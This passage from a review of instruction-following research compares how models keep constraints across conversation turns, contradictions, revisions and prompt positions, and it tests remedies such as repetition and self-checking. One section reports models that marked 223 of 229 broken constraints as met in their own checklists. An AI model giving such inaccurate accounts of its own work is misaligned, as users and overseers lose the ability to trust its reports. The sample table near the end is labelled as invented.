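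These comparisons are observational, and a model may wait longer on problems it is better at. But *Found in Conversation* (2026) changed the behaviour directly by training Llama 3.1 8B to wait while information was missing and then answer as it would have answered a single prompt. Accuracy on tasks delivered in pieces rose from 44.7% to 71.7%. The early pieces were no closer to the answer than before, so their position cannot have caused most of the original loss.

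Laban and colleagues did find that citations varied with the turn in which a document appeared. In their summary task, each message brought new documents. In summaries written at the eighth turn, 20% of citations were to documents from that turn, 13% to those from the first, and only 8% each to those from the second and third. This resembles the U-shaped curve for long prompts, with a stronger advantage at the end. All 15 models showed the pattern to some extent, though the more capable ones usually showed it less. However, the pattern concerns which sources a model cites and does not show that the model would neglect an instruction from the second turn.

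### The effect of the model's own answers

In *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) repeated the test by Laban and colleagues with five models. When the task arrived in pieces, performance on a scale from 0 to 1 fell by 0.137 for GPT-5.6 Luna, 0.164 for Grok 4.5 and 0.193 for GPT-4o. The researchers then replayed 2,973 of the conversations with the same user messages but replaced each of the model's earlier replies with the word "Acknowledged".

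Removing the replies raised the average score from 0.550 to 0.577, which recovered about a seventh of the average loss of about 0.186 across the five models. In a subset of 264 conversations, the gain was nearly the same whether the researchers used the single word (0.069) or repeated it to match the length of each original reply (0.068), so shorter conversations did not explain the gain.

The average gain is small because large effects in opposite directions partly cancel out. Scores rose by 0.223 for calls to software tools but fell by 0.133 for code, where an earlier draft can be useful. The edit removed good replies as well as bad ones, so bad replies do more harm than the net gain suggests.

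Li and colleagues also replaced one reply at a time in 237 conversations that had gone badly. In 63.7% of the conversations, at least one change improved the result. The size of the benefit had almost no correlation (−0.005) with the reply's distance from the final message. Some of the improvements were probably luck, because a second attempt at a failed task sometimes succeeds. When the researchers repeated 60 of the most effective changes twice, 43 had the same kind of effect in all three runs.

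Real conversations contain similar errors. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (Huang, Choshen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a judge model found that 14.3% of 729 replies by GPT-5.2 wrongly carried over something from an earlier reply. In one conversation, a user asked for code using a method called UMAP and later asked for t-SNE instead, but the new code kept a setting that belonged to UMAP.

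Huang and colleagues retested 96 carry-over errors after replacing the earlier replies with unrelated text of the same length, and the judge found that none recurred. Some drop was inevitable because the unrelated text contained no such mistake to repeat, but the result shows that length alone did not produce these errors.

### Pressure to improve a proposal

Later requests can also lead a model to stray from an earlier instruction even when they don't contradict it. *Constraint Adherence Under Iterative Pressure in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation* (Kruthof, 2026) measures this with DriftBench, a benchmark of 38 research briefs from 24 scientific fields. Each brief has five to eight firm constraints, such as a budget limit, and a list of forbidden approaches. Seven models wrote proposals in 2,116 runs.

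In the one-shot condition, the model wrote its proposal straight away. In the neutral condition, the conversation lasted six turns and the user's follow-ups said only "Continue". In the pressure condition, it also lasted six turns, but the user made requests such as "Make it more novel" and "Add one more component". A judge model rated how well the final proposal respected the constraints, from 0 to 4:

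| Condition | Mean adherence |
|---|---|
| One shot | 3.77 |
| Six turns, neutral | 3.66 |
| Six turns, pressure | 3.45 |

After an estimated correction for a change of judge, the neutral turns appear to have done no harm on average, and the pressure appears to have caused essentially the whole decline. Without the correction, the figures suggest that extra turns do some harm and pressure does more. Claude Opus 4.6 rated all the one-shot and pressure runs, but in the neutral condition GPT-5.4 rated the runs by Claude Sonnet 4.6, and Opus rated the rest. Where both judges rated Sonnet's proposals, GPT-5.4 gave them 0.81 points less. Sonnet wrote about a seventh of the proposals, so the change of judge would lower the neutral average by about 0.12. Adding that back gives about 3.78, the same as in one shot.

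Adherence declined under pressure regardless of the judge. It fell by 0.32 points from the one-shot condition to the pressure condition when Opus rated every run, and by 0.34 when GPT-5.4 did. Human raters found a violated constraint in 7.7% of the one-shot proposals they checked and 36.6% of those written under pressure.

### Restating a constraint and breaking it

After each of the first five turns, Kruthof copied the conversation and asked the model to restate the brief's constraints. The model could still see the brief, and its answer did not become part of the main conversation. Accuracy averaged 97.3% at the last check, and most of the errors came from answers by Gemini 3.1 Pro that the output limit cut short. Kruthof then counted how often a model restated the constraints correctly but wrote a final proposal that stretched or broke at least one of them. He calls this the "knows-but-violates"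 rate:

| Model | Judge: Claude Opus 4.6 | Judge: GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 7.9% | 42.1% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 15.8% | 68.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 25.0% | 80.3% |
| Qwen3 235B | 55.4% | 95.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 75.0% | 98.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 76.3% | 96.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 93.4% | 96.1% |

The rates depend so heavily on the judge that only GPT-5.4's place at the top is secure. They also overstate how serious most failures are, because a proposal that stretches one of eight constraints counts the same as one that breaks several. Opus rated 91% of the failed proposals as only stretching a constraint. Pressure did not cause every failure, since Flash-Lite's proposals already fell short in 42.1% of runs at the first turn, before any request for improvement.

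Accurate restatement is evidence that the model can still retrieve the constraint. The model may still neglect it while working, because a direct question about the constraints draws attention to them in a way that a request for novelty does not. "Knows" may also be too strong a word, since the models rarely showed any sign of recognising that they had departed from a constraint they could repeat. In their closing checklists, five of the models listed 229 of the 282 constraints that the judge considered stretched or broken, and marked 223 of those 229 as met.

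The timing of the decline suggests that the requests caused it, not the instruction's growing distance. Kruthof scored every turn for two models. Flash-Lite's adherence dropped at the second turn, when the pressure began, and then stayed roughly level. That one drop accounted for 88% of its total decline. GPT-5.4's adherence barely changed. If distance were responsible, adherence should have kept falling as the conversation grew. Even the longest conversation filled only 6.3% of the model's context window.

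### Results by turn for 2026 models

*ComplexIF* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, November 2026) is the most direct recent test of whether the turn in which an instruction appears affects how reliably models follow it, and it found no effect. It tested 14 models, including Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash. The part that programs can score has 1,245 conversations of 4 to 10 user turns, each with one to three constraints that the final reply must satisfy. One constraint always comes in the opening message, and any others come later.

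After adjusting for the type of constraint, Xu and colleagues found that models met constraints from the opening turn as often as those stated just before the final reply. Models also did no worse in longer conversations. The number of constraints mattered much more. Models met every constraint in 33.4% of conversations with one constraint and 12.5% of those with three, though they met individual constraints at roughly the same rate.

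The study's design makes an advantage for recent instructions harder to find. GPT-5.4 or Claude Opus 4.6 wrote all the earlier replies in advance, so no model under test could copy its own mistakes, except Opus in the 235 conversations where it had written the replies. The researchers also kept a conversation only if the model that wrote those replies could meet every constraint in at least one of eight attempts, which would remove some conversations where the early constraint was especially easy to lose. Models met only 37.5% of the constraints on average, and failures that would happen at any turn can hide a small effect of position.

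Models still lose a lot of accuracy when a task arrives over several turns. In *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on 414 tasks adapted from Laban and colleagues. Average accuracy was 91.7% when one message contained the whole task and 55.4% when the task arrived over several turns. The newest models often had only small losses on code. GPT-5.6 Luna fell from 96% to 93%, DeepSeek V4 Flash from 98% to 95%, and Claude Sonnet 5 from 97% to 88%.

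Part of the average loss may come from the test itself. On database queries, five of the eight models solved either 45 or 46 of the 107 problems when the task arrived in pieces, although these models differ greatly in size and ability. Such similar scores suggest that something in those conversations, such as a detail the simulated user failed to reveal clearly, made the remaining problems hard for every model.

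Chen and colleagues also added two messages in which the user asked about a requirement without changing it. Average accuracy fell by another 4.4 points. Claude Sonnet 5 dropped from 88% to 58% on code, while GPT-5.6 Luna lost one point. Extra discussion can therefore lower the accuracy of some current models, but each added turn also adds text and another model reply, so the result doesn't show whether the number of turns itself caused the drop.

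*TurnWise* (2026) also found a gap in chat ability, with GPT-5 Chat doing worse in conversations than in its own single-turn answers. Ten turns may be too few to reveal a gradual decline. In *SEQUOR* (2026), which uses 50-turn conversations, accuracy on even a single unchanged constraint fell by more than 11% between the first turn and the last.

### When fading is a position effect

Fading is a position effect only if the same instruction succeeds more often when given in a later turn. *ComplexIF* comes close to testing this and finds no difference within ten turns. The 39% drop doesn't measure this effect because it compares one message with several, rather than an early piece with a late one. DriftBench always puts the brief first, so it cannot show whether models would follow a later brief more reliably under the same pressure.

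The model's own replies are a borderline case. Moving an instruction to a later turn leaves fewer replies in which the model can break it and then copy the mistake. Users would therefore see a real advantage for late instructions even if distance had no effect on how well the model uses them, as also happens when edits overwrite earlier work. If copied mistakes are the cause, the advantage should disappear when every version of the conversation contains the same compliant replies. If it remains, distance or attention becomes a more plausible cause, as in the experiments on fading attention to the system prompt.

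To separate the effect of pressure from that of position, a tester could state a DriftBench budget limit either in the first message or just before the last request for improvement, and keep all the requests the same. If the proposal exceeded the budget equally often in both versions, the requests would be the cause and the limit's position would not matter. The decline over 50 turns in *SEQUOR* also needs a test that separates position from self-imitation, since a model that breaks a constraint at turn 20 could copy that mistake in the next 30 turns.

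## When a later instruction contradicts or replaces an earlier one

"The later instruction wins" can mean two different things. Suppose a user asks for an article in exactly three paragraphs and then asks for no digits. A model that follows whichever instruction comes first 85% of the time and whichever comes second 95% of the time is biased toward later instructions. Every instruction it misses is a failure, because it could have followed both.

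Suppose the user asks for exactly three paragraphs and then for exactly five. The model can't follow both instructions. If it writes five paragraphs in 95% of its answers and three in the other 5%, it follows the later instruction 90 percentage points more often, but that may be what the user wants. A user who says "Make it five instead" has replaced the first instruction. Two contradictory lines in one long prompt are more likely to be a mistake, and the best response may be to ask which one the user meant.

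### Contradictions inside one prompt

In *ConInstruct*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied contradictions of this second kind. They wrote 100 requests for emails, stories, plans and similar texts, and GPT-4o added constraints on content, keywords, phrases, length, format and style. GPT-4o then wrote new constraints that contradicted the existing ones, and human annotators corrected the results. For example, a prompt that asks for an email of exactly five sentences might also ask for at least ten. As a baseline, the researchers scored seven models on the prompts without contradictions, and the models did worst on length constraints.

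To test the effect of order, He and colleagues took 100 prompts for each of three kinds of contradiction (content, keywords and phrases) and put the new constraint either before or after the original. GPT-4o judged which constraint each answer followed, and its judgments matched human labels in 90 of the 100 cases they checked. Models followed each constraint more often when it came second, so the result does not depend on one being easier or more clearly worded. The researchers concluded that models are more likely to follow a conflicting constraint the later it appears.

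A larger study, *Position, Role or Label?* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026), found the opposite within a single message. Claude Opus 5 agents wrote 1,080 scenarios with mutually exclusive instructions, such as two different letter-case styles for the field names in a file, and the researchers reviewed each batch. They tested 14 open-weight models, most of them both with and without a reasoning step, for a total of 26 configurations. A program checked which instruction each reply followed. When the two instructions shared a message, the first prevailed in 72% to 95% of the replies that followed either one. When each instruction had its own message, the first prevailed in only 23% to 63%, and the later message had the advantage in 16 of the 26 configurations.

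The two studies used different models and very different prompts, so several things could explain the disagreement, including where the task appears. In *ConInstruct* the task comes first, so a contradiction after it may look like a correction. Laddha and colleagues usually put the task last. They also found that, in Qwen 3 models, the later of two messages prevailed 17 to 29 percentage points less often when both came before the task. The last of several contradictory lines in a prompt therefore may not decide the answer.

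Models seldom point out the contradiction. GPT-4o answered prompts containing one or two conflicts without mentioning them 97.5% of the time, although it detected conflicts well when asked to look for them. When He and colleagues told it to check for conflicts first, it asked for clarification on 96% of the prompts with a conflict, but also on 40% of those without one.

### Why these results do not apply to compatible instructions

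A very small difference in influence between two instructions can decide which one a model follows when they conflict, but have no effect when they are compatible. Suppose a model follows any instruction whose influence on the answer is at least 1 unit, and an early instruction has an influence of 5.0 and a late one 5.1. If the two are compatible, the model always follows both, so the gap between their compliance rates is zero. If they conflict and the stronger one prevails, the model always follows the late one, and the gap is 100 percentage points.

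The model may also have learned that a later instruction replaces an earlier one it conflicts with. To apply that rule, the model has to recognise the earlier instruction, not overlook it. The rule would not lead the model to drop a ban on digits because a limit on sentence length came after it, since the two instructions don't conflict.

The size of the effects also shows that conflicting instructions differ from compatible ones. When two instructions in one message conflicted, Laddha and colleagues found that models followed the first 45 to 89 points more often than the second. Neither Vasileva nor Elder and colleagues found a gap close to this in short lists of compatible instructions.

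### When message rank overrides order

Under OpenAI's rules, a system message should prevail over a later user message that contradicts it. Whether it does depends heavily on the model's training. Laddha and colleagues tested models with a policy at the start of the system message and a conflicting line later. Among replies that followed one of the two instructions, Qwen 3 models followed the policy in 6% to 17% and Qwen 3.5 models in 12% to 42%. OpenAI's two gpt-oss models, which the company trained to rank messages by role, followed it in 63% and 76%. When replies that followed neither instruction are counted too, the larger gpt-oss model followed the policy about half the time and the smaller one about a third of the time.

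### When the user revises a requirement

Strong models usually follow a simple correction. In *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, a Microsoft Research study, Tack, Laban and Neville (2026) turned problems from four existing benchmarks into conversations. They worked backwards from each original problem to create the earlier turns. By the last turn, the request matches the original problem, so the benchmark's own checker can score the final answer. In a revision, the user corrects an earlier detail, such as asking for a restaurant in New York and then changing the location to Brooklyn. In a task switch, the user first asks for something related, such as finding a restaurant before booking a table. In a reveal, the user adds a missing detail.

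They tested nine models. The table gives GPT-5.5's accuracy when each kind of change happened twice:

| Benchmark | One message | Revisions only | Task switches only | Reveals, revisions and switches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School maths | 99.0% | 97.0% | 87.5% | 80.5% |
| Database queries | 80.0% | 77.0% | 65.0% | 71.0% |
| Web search | 65.0% | 61.0% | 62.0% | 57.0% |
| Software repair | 86.0% | 90.0% | 82.0% | 80.0% |

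Revisions alone changed accuracy by no more than 4 points, which could easily be chance because the benchmarks have only 50 to 200 problems each. Task switches lowered accuracy much more on maths and database queries. When Tack and colleagues asked GPT-5.1 after each turn of a maths conversation what the user currently wanted, it was right 96% of the time after two revisions and 82% after two switches. Replacing one value with another therefore seems easier than working out which details from an old task still apply to a new one.

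*SEQUOR* tested how 11 models handle changes to standing instructions over 50 turns, using constraints taken from real conversations. In one version, the user replaced the current constraint every five or ten turns. Average accuracy returned to its first-turn level at each replacement, so models followed a new constraint as well at turn 41 as at turn 1. Accuracy then often fell faster than it had after the first turn.

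Adding constraints was much harder than replacing them. When the user added a second and then a third constraint, average accuracy fell by 63% between the first and last turns. Part of this fall was inevitable, because a turn counted as correct only if the answer met every current constraint, and the last turn had three instead of one. But as soon as the user added the third constraint, accuracy also dropped below that of conversations in which the user had given three constraints at the start.

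Distance cannot explain that result, because the added constraints were more recent than those given at the start. One possible explanation is that models sometimes treat an addition as a replacement and drop the older constraint. Measuring success rates separately for the old and new constraints would test this. If this is right, treating later instructions as replacements helps a model handle corrections but hurts it when the user only wants to add something.

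In *SEQUOR*, a new constraint can replace an old one without contradicting it. A user might replace "be snarky" with "avoid pronouns", and a model that did both would get full marks, so measuring whether a model stops following an old instruction requires a different test.

### When the user withdraws an instruction

Zhu (2026), in *Dead text or binding clause?*, ran such a test on programming tasks. The user asks for several extra helper functions, then withdraws one of those requests before receiving the code. The model relapses if the code still contains the withdrawn function. Qwen3 8B relapsed in 1.1% of cases with two such requests in the conversation, 23.8% with five, and 40.3% with eight. Two stronger models, Qwen3-Max and Kimi K2.7 Code, never relapsed in about 600 attempts each.

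The model wrote code only once, at the end, so its relapses did not come from copying its own earlier work. The relapse rate was 23% immediately after the user withdrew the request and barely changed over the next few turns.

Varshney and Yadav (2026), in *StateWise*, studied relapse in ordinary writing tasks, with scripted conversations of four to eight turns in which the user adds, changes and withdraws constraints. They measured two rates:

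- persistence = the share of current constraints that the answer meets
- relapse = the share of withdrawn or replaced constraints that the answer still meets

An answer can meet a withdrawn constraint by accident, so the relapse rate covers only constraints that the model would meet at most 10% of the time without being asked. For example, it counts an answer written entirely in capitals after the user has withdrawn that request, but not an answer that avoids a word the user no longer prohibits.

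The researchers then trained Llama 3.1 8B in several ways and tested each version on 300 conversations:

| Training | Persistence | Relapse |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79.9% | 13.0% |
| Single prompts with constraints | 84.7% | 16.4% |
| Conversations with changing constraints | 85.3% | 24.6% |
| The same, plus training against relapse | 83.4% | 9.4% |

Training on single prompts made the model better at following current constraints but worse at dropping old ones. The confidence intervals for the two relapse rates overlap, so the increase is uncertain on its own, but the rate also rose by a similar amount in a second set of conversations, from 11.0% to 14.8%.

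A likely reason is that every constraint in a single training prompt applies, so the training rewards the model for following any constraint it reads and never includes one it should ignore. In a conversation, a withdrawn request remains in the text, and after this training the model responds more strongly to that request too.

Training on conversations with withdrawals nearly doubled the original relapse rate, to 24.6%. Stronger compliance in general cannot account for such a large rise, because relapse would have reached only about 13.9% if it had grown in proportion to persistence. The model also learned to list current and withdrawn constraints before each answer. With familiar types of constraint, the list was exactly right 92% of the time, but the model often followed a constraint it had just listed as withdrawn.

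Varshney and Yadav attribute this to the choice of training examples. They had removed answers with relapses from the training data, so nothing in it marked a relapse as bad. In the last stage, they trained the model to prefer one of two answers to the same conversation, usually one that did not relapse over one that did. This cut relapse to 9.4% with little loss of persistence. Pairs that only contrasted following and breaking a current constraint raised both rates again, which supports their explanation. However, the full training lowered the model's IFEval score from 72.5% to 66.0%.

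Reminding an untrained model of what the user has withdrawn can make it relapse more often. Llama relapsed 14.8% of the time when the researchers added a correct list of current constraints to each prompt, and 38.0% of the time when the list also named the withdrawn constraints under a heading with an instruction not to follow them. But in Zhu's programming test, relapse fell from 13.5% to 8.7% with a one-sentence note that a request no longer applied, so the effect may depend on the model, the task or the wording. Both studies found frequent relapse only in models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, and Zhu's results suggest that it may be rare in much stronger ones.

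### Traces of the abandoned version

A model can follow a new instruction fully and still mention the old one. *AFVE-Bench* (Chu, 2026) gives the example of a guide for software developers. The user first asks for a guide that describes persistent logins, then for a version based on checking each request separately. The new guide describes the right method but opens by contrasting it with "the earlier persistent-login approach", which its readers have never heard of.

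Chu tested 11 model configurations on 192 conversations in English and Chinese, and human annotators scored the results. In 2,388 responses, the model fully adopted the new version after the user had first asked for the old one, but 472 of these (19.8%) still contained a trace of the old version. Nearly 90% of those 472 contrasted the new version with the old. The share of responses with a trace ranged from 5.3% for Llama 4 Maverick to 32.9% for DeepSeek V4 Flash, with GPT-5 at 11.5% and Claude Sonnet 5 at 23.9%.

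The earlier request may not cause these traces. In a third of the conversations, the user never asked for the old version, although the background material still described it as an option. In those conversations, traces appeared in 19.3% of the responses that adopted the requested version, almost the same as after one earlier request (20.5%) or two (19.0%). Models may tend to explain a choice by mentioning the alternative, wherever in the conversation it appeared.

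## What moving, repeating or checking instructions achieves

Moving an instruction helps only if its position was the problem. A model that cannot count words will miss a word limit wherever the limit appears in the prompt. Other causes are addressed by repeating instructions, rewriting the list and checking the answer, so each remedy needs its own evidence.

### Moving instructions to the start or end

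The companies that make the models publish advice on where to place instructions. The table compares OpenAI's *Using GPT-4.1* and *Using GPT-6.2*, Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, and two Google guides to Gemini 3, one for customers of its cloud platform and one for developers who use the Gemini API.

| Guide | Where to put instructions | Support given |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-4.1 | both before and after a long document; if only once, before it | OpenAI's own tests, without figures |
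| OpenAI, GPT-6.2 | reusable instructions at the start; instructions for a single request go after the input | lower cost; nothing on compliance |
| Anthropic, current Claude models | below the documents, when these exceed about 20,000 tokens | a claim of better performance, without figures |
| Google, cloud platform | bans, format rules and word counts at the end | a warning that the model may drop them if they come too early, without figures |
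| Google, Gemini API | key constraints and output format at the start; after the documents if these are long | none |

All of this is advice, and none of the guides reports compliance by position. The closest to data is in a June 2026 version of the Claude guide, where Anthropic said that placing the question at the end gave a gain of up to 30%. That figure is a best case and applies to questions about long documents, not rules about the answer.

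The advice also conflicts. When a prompt contains a long document and a single copy of the instructions, OpenAI recommends putting the instructions above the document, and Anthropic recommends putting them below it. Both could be right for their own models. Google's two guides, however, give different advice for the same models. One puts format rules last, and the other puts them first unless the prompt contains a long document.

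Some advice about where to put text in a prompt is meant to save money, not to improve compliance. OpenAI's *Prompt engineering* recommends putting reused text first so that prompt caching can reuse the computation for an opening that many requests share.

Experiments don't support a general rule about where to put instructions either. Moving 160 rules from the system message to the user message helped Claude Haiku and hurt Gemini Flash, and the benefit of putting hard constraints first was found mostly in small, older models. Moving instructions also has a limit, because only one can be last.

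### Repeating instructions

*Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs* (2025) tested sending the whole prompt twice. Across Gemini, GPT, Claude and DeepSeek models answering without reasoning, the repeated prompt beat the single prompt in 47 of 70 tests and lost in none. With reasoning on, repetition made little difference or helped slightly. The tests measured accuracy on standard benchmarks, so they are only indirect evidence about following a list of rules.

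Causal masking, which lets each token draw only on itself and earlier tokens, may explain why repeating a prompt helps. In a second copy of the tidal-power prompt, even the vectors for the first instruction can draw on all five instructions. Reasoning models often restate parts of the request before they answer, which may be why they gain less from repetition.

Repeating the whole prompt does not reverse attention dilution, because it doubles the competing text too. Take an instruction token with a score advantage of 5 over 1,000 other tokens:

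- one copy of everything: e⁵ / (e⁵ + 1,000) = 13%
- two copies of everything: 2e⁵ / (2e⁵ + 2,000) = 13%
- two copies of the instruction only: 2e⁵ / (2e⁵ + 1,000) = 23%

When a rule is buried in a long document or conversation, repeating only the rule therefore addresses the problem more directly, and it also puts a copy close to the answer. This fits OpenAI's advice to put instructions at both ends of a long document, and Anthropic's advice to add reminders to the user's messages in very long conversations.

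A small experiment suggests that increasing a model's attention to an instruction can help the model follow it, but can also make the model drift into discussing it. *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers* (2026) tested this on a 1.5-billion-parameter model whose system prompt told it to answer only in French. When the user wrote in English for eight turns, the model stayed in French throughout 78% of conversations with normal attention and 84% to 91% with increased attention, a difference of only two to four conversations out of 32. But when the model had to produce one very long answer, the share of outputs that drifted into discussing the instruction rose from 19% to between 56% and 69%. Repeating a rule is a gentler change than altering attention directly, so it may cause less of this drift.

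### Grouping and merging a long list

Anand and Chattaraj (2026), in *Instruction Stacking Collapse*, tested a remedy for long lists on three models. They drew random lists of 1 to 20 instructions from a pool of 22 that a program can check, such as answering in valid JSON (a data format), using at most 50 words, or adding a section headed "Assumptions". The tasks were requests for advice. The share of instructions followed fell steeply:

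| Instructions in the prompt | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5 mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96.4% | 95.9% | 96.4% |
| 5 | 82.7% | 82.3% | 84.5% |
| 16 | 62.1% | 53.5% | 25.9% |
| 20 | 60.4% | 43.3% | 20.0% |

Part of this loss was unavoidable. Anand and Chattaraj deliberately left contradictions in the lists, and 15 of the 231 pairs of instructions conflict. For example, an answer can't have both at most 50 words and at least 150, and the JSON instruction conflicts with nine others. The best possible answer would meet 18 of the full 22 instructions, or between 80% and 90% of a list of 20. Sonnet's 60% is therefore closer to the maximum than it looks.

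As a remedy, a single call to Claude Sonnet 4.6 rewrote the list before the target model received it. The rewrite grouped the instructions by type, merged overlapping ones and stated which should take priority in a conflict. It put them in a numbered checklist with format rules last, and ended with a reminder to verify every item. A developer can reuse the same rewrite for every request.

Over lists of 8 to 20 instructions, the rewrite raised GPT-5 mini's rate by 11.0 percentage points and Gemini's by 3.3. Sonnet's fell by 1.2 points, which chance could explain. Two control conditions help to show what made the difference. One sorted the original instructions by category without rewording them, and the other padded the prompt with extra text. These are the results for lists of 20:

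| Prompt | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5 mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 62.7% | 45.3% | 20.4% |
| Sorted only | 50.1% | 46.3% | 21.4% |
| Padded only | 48.6% | 48.2% | 21.2% |
| Rewritten | 56.0% | 50.3% | 32.2% |

Sorting alone raised the two weaker models' rates by only one point each, so the change in order does not explain GPT-5 mini's gain. Sorting lowered Sonnet's rate by almost 13 points, but padding lowered it by 14, so order may not explain that loss either. The controls do not separate the effect of merging from that of the priority notes or the closing reminder, and any of these could have produced most of the gain.

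Anand and Chattaraj then tried the rewrite on smaller and larger models from the same three companies, again with 20 instructions. Claude Haiku gained 9 points and Gemini Flash-Lite 7. The largest models changed little, with GPT-5.5 gaining 4 points, Claude Opus losing 2 and Gemini Pro losing 1. Each result comes from a single run. Anand and Chattaraj suggest that a strong model already works out the structure of a messy list as it reads. They compared the rewrite only with random lists and altered versions of them, so rewriting a list that a person had organised well might help less.

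### Do instructions interfere with each other?

Anand and Chattaraj attribute the collapse to conflicts between pairs of instructions, while Vasileva's CSE benchmark found that failures were nearly independent. The two studies measured different things. For each pair, Anand and Chattaraj compared how often a model followed both instructions together with what its success on each one alone would predict:

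interaction = *P*(A and B together) − *P*(A alone) × *P*(B alone)

Vasileva looked at prompts that already contained several constraints and checked whether failing one made failing another more likely. Suppose a model follows each of two instructions 90% of the time alone and 80% of the time together, and its failures are independent. It then follows both in 64% of answers. The formula multiplies the two rates measured alone and predicts 81%, which gives a conflict of 17 points, but the correlation between failures is zero.

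Two instructions can also conflict completely without producing a correlation. If a model always outputs JSON and omits a required heading, neither result varies, so no correlation can be calculated. Near-independence in CSE therefore does not rule out interference. A negative interaction also does not show that two instructions compete, because adding a second instruction may only make everything harder.

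Other results in the stacking study also weaken the case for conflict as the main cause. For Sonnet, about 12% of pairs, excluding impossible ones, did significantly worse together than predicted, although that figure falls outside the published confidence interval of 4.6% to 11.6%. Sonnet had 41 conflicting pairs, including impossible ones, and 42 that did better together than predicted. GPT-5 mini had the fewest conflicting pairs of the three models (36) but the steepest decline. Anand and Chattaraj attribute its decline to accumulation instead, which is close to Vasileva's account.

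Conflicts between instructions still matter to prompt writers. In one prompt with eight instructions, GPT-5 mini answered in JSON, which broke four other rules, including a lowercase rule and a required heading. No reordering or rewording would have let the model follow all of them, so the remedy there is to delete either the JSON rule or the rules that conflict with it.

### Starting again with one complete prompt

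When a conversation has gone wrong, the user can start a new one and state every current requirement in a single message. This removes the distance to early messages, the model's faulty drafts and any withdrawn instructions, which are all suspected causes of the problem, but it doesn't reduce the number of current requirements.

The evidence for starting over with a fresh prompt is indirect. In *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't*, models did much better when one message held the whole task, but they received that message at the start, so the test doesn't show whether a fresh prompt helps after a conversation has already failed. SWE-IF found that giving one instruction per turn usually improved compliance with code-style rules. A fresh prompt therefore makes most sense when later messages changed the task itself or supplied missing parts of it.

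Clearing the history while keeping the faulty draft is a weaker step. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested it in *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, using conversations in which a model had begun to repeat earlier drafts. They kept the task, the latest draft and a report of its errors, and deleted everything else. Llama 3.1 8B then produced a new draft at the next step 42 percentage points more often, and GLM-4 9B 49 points more often. Final success rose much less, from about 11% to 22% for Llama and from 3% to 8% for GLM. In tests with other models and tasks, final success mostly changed by between −1 and +6 points.

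### Checking and revising

Checking the answer after the model writes it can catch a broken rule, whether the rule's position or something else caused the failure. Elder and colleagues' version, Instruction Boosting, also repairs the answer. It raised the share of instructions followed by up to 7 percentage points with two instructions and up to 4 with ten.

When a revision fails, either the check missed the error or the model could not fix it. Self-checks often miss errors. In DriftBench, models marked as met nearly all the constraints they had broken. Jiang and colleagues removed this problem by having a program report every remaining violation exactly, with details such as the current word count, the target and the number of words to add or cut. Each of 19 model configurations could revise its draft up to eight times and succeeded only if a single draft met all the constraints.

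There were 480 tasks of each of three kinds. Length tasks set an exact word count and phrases to keep. Word tasks required particular words, sometimes in particular places. Combined tasks joined a number of sentences with forbidden words or limits on sentence length. The table gives the share of tasks in which every constraint came to hold, including first drafts that needed no revision:

| Model | Length | Words | Combined | Mean |
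|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 99.6% | 99.8% | 100.0% | 99.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 99.0% | 98.8% | 99.2% | 99.0% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 96.2% | 82.3% | 99.8% | 92.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 79.4% | 50.8% | 97.3% | 75.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 70.1% | 54.8% | 97.1% | 74.0% |
| Qwen3 32B | 30.0% | 40.2% | 97.9% | 56.0% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 1.5% | 24.2% | 26.5% | 17.4% |
| All 19 | 42.2% | 47.3% | 77.1% | 55.5% |

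An exact checker and a few revisions almost solve the problem for the two best models. Many others fail even when told exactly what is wrong. Differences in first drafts don't explain this, because results also varied widely when Llama 3.1 8B and three other small models revised the same drafts in length tasks. Llama succeeded 76% to 85% of the time, and the others 8% to 34%. One version of Qwen3 typically left the word count unchanged, whether it was asked to cut 10 words, add 20, or do something in between.

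In 79% to 90% of failed attempts, depending on the kind of task, at least one draft matched an earlier one character for character. Between 49% and 71% of failed attempts ended with the same draft three times in a row. Models that had repeated a draft by the fourth revision were much less likely to succeed in the remaining four, even after Jiang and colleagues adjusted for how far the draft was from its target. A repeated draft is therefore a good signal to stop and try a different model or a new first draft, although the repetition may be a symptom of the difficulty rather than its cause.

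### A check with ten rotations

Anyone who can send prompts to a model from a program can measure its position effect directly. These ten instructions are compatible, and a short program can check each one:

1. Begin with the word "Imagine".
2. Use exactly three paragraphs.
3. Write exactly 12 sentences.
4. Use between 120 and 160 words.
5. Keep every sentence under 20 words.
6. Do not use any digits.
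7. Do not use any commas.
8. Include the word "therefore".
9. Put exactly one phrase in double quotation marks.
10. End with a question.

The tester writes 50 short tasks, such as an article on tidal power for a school newsletter. For each task, the tester shuffles the ten instructions once and then rotates the list to make ten versions. If *i* is an instruction's place in the shuffled list and *v* is the version from 1 to 10:

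position = ((*i* − *v*) mod 10) + 1

Every instruction then occupies every position once per task. One answer to each of the 500 prompts gives 5,000 checks, or 500 per position. The results might look like this (the figures are invented):

| Position | Passes out of 500 | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 421 | 84.2% |
| 2 | 409 | 81.8% |
| 3 | 402 | 80.4% |
| 4 | 398 | 79.6% |
| 5 | 396 | 79.2% |
| 6 | 392 | 78.4% |
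| 7 | 401 | 80.2% |
| 8 | 388 | 77.6% |
| 9 | 390 | 78.0% |
| 10 | 385 | 77.0% |

The first position scores 7.2 points higher than the last, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 2 to 12 points. This is evidence of primacy if the tester had planned to compare those two positions, but not if the tester searched the table for the largest gap, because the best and worst of ten positions typically differ by 5 or 6 points by chance alone, and by more than 8 points about one time in twenty.

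Near 80% compliance, and with independent checks, the sample-size formula gives the smallest effects that this test would detect four times out of five:

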